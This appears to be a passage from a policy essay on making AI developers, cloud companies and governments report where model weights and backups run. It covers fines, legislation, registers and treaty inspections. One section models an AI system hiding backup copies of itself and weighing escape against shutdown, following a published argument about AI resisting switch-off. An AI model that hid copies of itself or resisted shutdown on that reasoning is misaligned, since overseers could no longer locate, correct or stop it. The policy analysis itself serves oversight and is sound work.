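A company that is thinking only about money will compare what it gains by concealing a copy, *G*, with the fine, *F*, multiplied by the probability of detection, *p*. The fine deters it if

$$p \times F > G$$

Under the EU's 3 per cent cap, the Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion at most €300 million. If the company thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most €30 million.

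Whether €30 million is enough depends on what the company would gain by lying. In an ordinary month, it gains almost nothing by leaving a backup off the list, so even a much smaller fine should persuade it to keep good records. But if the overseer has ordered it to delete a model that brings in €1 billion a year, a hidden copy might be worth hundreds of millions. The expected fine would then be small by comparison, making the duty harder to enforce when the overseer most needs the information.

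A 10 per cent chance of detection is also generous, because only logs, bills and informers are likely to reveal an undeclared copy. At 1 per cent, the expected fine falls to €3 million. Raising it back to €30 million would take a fine of €3 billion, which is 30 per cent of turnover and ten times the EU maximum. Improving the chance of detection would probably be cheaper.

American state penalties are much smaller for a company of this size. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so with a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is at most $100,000. SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but its penalties apply only to large ones. New York's maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation.

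Daily fines suit a concealed backup better than a single fine, because the offence lasts as long as the copy does. At the FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day, hiding a copy for a year could cost a company $365 million. The Kill Switch Act would set a limit of $2 million a day. The limit would rise to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year, if a company defied an emergency order, when the temptation to cheat is greatest.

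Daily fines can also discourage honesty. Suppose the company finds the forgotten drive in Dublin a year after its first manifest was due. At $2 million a day it could owe $730 million for an oversight, so the manager's safest choice would be to wipe the drive and tell nobody. The overseer would never learn that a copy had been in a desk, or whether anyone had used it. The Kill Switch Act excuses a trivial violation or technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery, and it requires officials setting a fine to consider whether the company came forward voluntarily. A location duty would need similar rules.

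Fines have no effect on a thief with no known address and little effect on a bankrupt company. In addition to fining other operators, the overseer could withhold something they need, such as permission to run, access to chips or, as in Brin's scheme, other people's willingness to do business with them.

### Finding the right company in the right country

An enforcer must be able to penalize whoever is liable, who may be in a different country from the machines. Regulators of large markets have more leverage than those of small ones because companies want access to their customers. A company that wants to sell in Europe, for example, has to stay on good terms with the European Commission. A company with no customers, staff or property in a country can usually ignore its fines.

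The registration rules in the FRONTIER Act would at least identify who is responsible. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to file a disclosure statement before it could develop or run a frontier model. The statement would give the company's names, principal place of business, US offices, main owners and three contacts. The company would have to renew it each year and whenever a frontier model changes owner. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, New York will require a similar statement listing a company's identity, contact details and ownership.

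Statements like these record where a company is legally based but not where its machines are. Requiring renewal when the owner changes resembles the controller trigger for migrations, but it would miss a model that moved to another cloud company without being sold. The specific penalty for operating without a current statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a company spending a billion dollars on AI could choose to pay rather than comply.

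A location duty could be added to the form in a few lines. Whether a US state could add them by itself may depend on Congress. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not yet published the text of a bill.

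If an emergency order reached the right company, the government would still depend on that company to carry it out. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers. Officials would check compliance afterwards through audits, operating data and inspections. To confirm a shutdown, they would need a list of the system's locations, which the bill doesn't require anyone to keep. It does require the company to preserve the weights when it receives an order. This helps investigators and allows the system to be restored, but means at least one copy survives every shutdown.

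### Duties on cloud companies

Most proposals put the duty on the developer, who can identify each model and has the most to lose. A cloud company knows which machine and building each account is using, and can still answer questions if the developer goes bankrupt or loses its passwords.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. The proposal would not have covered someone who rented eight GPUs to run a finished model. A rule that made AI systems report their location would have to apply to much smaller rentals, which are far more numerous.

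Suppose a cloud company has 20,000 customers who rent enough hardware to run a compressed copy of Mistral Large 4, and one of them is running a stolen model. A monitoring program that always catches that customer and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the others would produce about 200 false alarms and one real one. To investigate the alarms, the company would have to look at what its customers were doing, and hospitals and banks would object.

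It seems more sensible to ask cloud companies for information they already have. They could keep the machine logs suggested earlier and confirm the locations that registered operators report. If a developer left Oslo off its manifest, the cloud company's records could then reveal the omission. This check would not work if the developer owned the data centre itself, as the largest developers often do.

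### A duty on the AI system itself

An AI system that has copied itself to rented hardware may be the only party that knows where it is, so some people would like to put the duty to report on the system itself. The law would then need a way to punish the system for failing to report, and it is hard to see what that could be.

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that legal duties alone would have little effect on an advanced AI with its own goals. Such a system is currently its developer's property, and the developer has good reason to switch it off or retrain it if, for example, its goals match the developer's by only 40 per cent and a replacement's would match by 80 per cent. Because either step would stop the system from achieving its goals, it has good reason to resist, which gives humans more reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma,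 in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The threat of punishment would do little to deter the system, because it already expects to be switched off.

Suppose a developer will delete a system's hidden backup and replace the system, whether the system reports the backup or someone else finds it. The system can then only gain by saying nothing, because the backup might never be found.

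Let *V* be what a successful escape is worth to the system and *q* the probability that it succeeds. Let *W* be what the system can expect to keep if it reports, and *s* the probability that humans shut it down anyway. It has a reason to report if

$$(1 - s) \times W > q \times V$$

Under present law *s* is close to 1, so the left-hand side is close to zero and even a small chance of escape is worth taking. Suppose instead, using invented figures, that *V* is 100, *q* is 10 per cent and *s* falls to 20 per cent. The system should then report if *W* is more than 12.5. Besides making escape harder, an overseer can therefore encourage reporting by giving the system more to lose or by making an honest report less likely to lead to a shutdown.

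Salib and Goldstein would do this by giving such systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies can. Humans might offer computing power, for example, in return for a cure for a type of cancer. Each bargain leaves both sides better off, and the prospect of many more gives both a reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein think a right to be left running would not be enough by itself, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and because it would help one side only at the other's expense.

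Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not solve every problem. The promise may not be credible, since a legislature can repeal property rights as well as the right to stay switched on. Salib and Goldstein could reply that repealing the rights would lose humans the benefits of trade, but this depends on humans having something to trade. They expect humans to keep a comparative advantage even if AI systems become better at everything, because an AI's time may be so valuable that it makes sense to leave less valuable tasks to people.

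Giving AI systems the rights to own money and sign contracts as a reward for honesty would make a hidden copy easier to run, because a system with those rights can rent eight GPUs in its own name. Confiscating the registered instance's property as a punishment may also fail to deter it from hiding a copy. The hidden copy would lose nothing, and if the two share the same goals, they may consider the punishment worth accepting.

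The argument also applies only to systems that have goals of their own and plan strategically. If a system is indifferent to its own survival, property gives it no reason to report, and engineers can program the reports instead. Relying on the system's duty would be unwise while there is still a company that can be fined. An overseer might still use the point about *s* without granting any rights, by promising that the developer will archive any hidden copy a system discloses rather than delete it.

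### Countries that refuse to take part

An operator can avoid the rules by moving to a country that has none. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty meant to ensure that no country is without rules. The treaty's purpose is to stop the development of AI much more capable than humans, but an international reporting duty would need similar enforcement mechanisms.

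The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its executive council, which could admit others. Members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and would approve and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. To check this, they would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how they were used. Finding the chips would require mandatory reports, intelligence work, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. In a challenge inspection, one country's suspicion is enough for inspectors to be sent to a site that another country has not declared.

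Countries that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure. Those that stayed out would face controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, economic sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt their development of superintelligence if necessary. Scher and colleagues think the two leading powers could bring in nearly everyone else. They also argue that a smaller agreement would fail. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

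Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. Even if it did, many of the treaty's enforcement measures would work less well for backups. They consider verification practical because developing frontier models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Running a finished model may take only four chips. A country that refuses to join could also store other people's backups without owning any advanced chips, so export controls on those chips would not prevent this.

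Challenge inspections have a similar limit. A data centre with thousands of chips will still be there when inspectors arrive a few days later, but someone can move a weights file out of the building in half an hour. Countries have also been reluctant to request these inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed them since 1997, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A wrong accusation is embarrassing, and accusations about hidden disks would often be wrong or impossible to prove.

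A treaty could still be useful for what members do declare. They could exchange lists of the data centres that run their most capable models and let inspectors check machines and fingerprints against the lists. If a member then lost control of a system, the other members would know where to look first. This could work even if declarations were incomplete and some countries stayed out, but governments would have to trust one another, or an agency, with the addresses.

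### Power in the overseer's hands

An office that can find and stop every important AI system has great power, and a register of locations would make that power easier to use. A government could switch off the systems of a company whose owner had offended it, or threaten to. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would create some authoritarian risk, though they think the present course carries more.

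Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the Kill Switch Act is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. He also fears a false baseline of safety, in which companies meet the government's standard and stop there when they might have competed to do better. This could easily happen with a manifest, because once the regulator has matched the fingerprints of twelve listed copies, nobody has much reason to look for a thirteenth. A rule could reduce the problem by giving credit to companies that find and report their own omissions.

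The Kill Switch Act limits the government's power. Before issuing an order, the Secretary must find that an incident has occurred and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate, and Congress receives a report on it. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Those safeguards are weaker than they look. A request for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, and it goes to the same department that issued the order. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as denied. An order could therefore keep a system switched off for a week before anyone independent reviewed it. Only the company can appeal under these rules, so hospitals that rely on the system would depend on the company to do so. Quick orders are necessary in a real emergency, but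 the bill could make them expire after a few days unless a judge extended them.

A register of backup locations would have to be secret, so the public couldn't tell whether officials were misusing it. California limits access to reports on internal use to staff who need them, exempts the reports from its public records law, and publishes only anonymous totals about incidents. Addresses of backups would need at least as much protection. One remedy is to log every time an official opens an entry, much as an operator would log every read of the weights, and send the log to a court or a legislative committee.

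Under the FRONTIER Act, any state attorney general could choose to receive the incident reports that developers send to the Commerce Department, which would make it harder for one office to hide or misuse a report. But if location lists were shared the same way, a thief could steal them by breaking into any one of up to fifty more offices, so a split register would be safer.

The register should also include the government's own systems. SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. If a location duty had the same exception, officials would know where every company's systems were, but nobody outside the government could locate the government's systems. The committee that received the access log could also hold the list of government systems.
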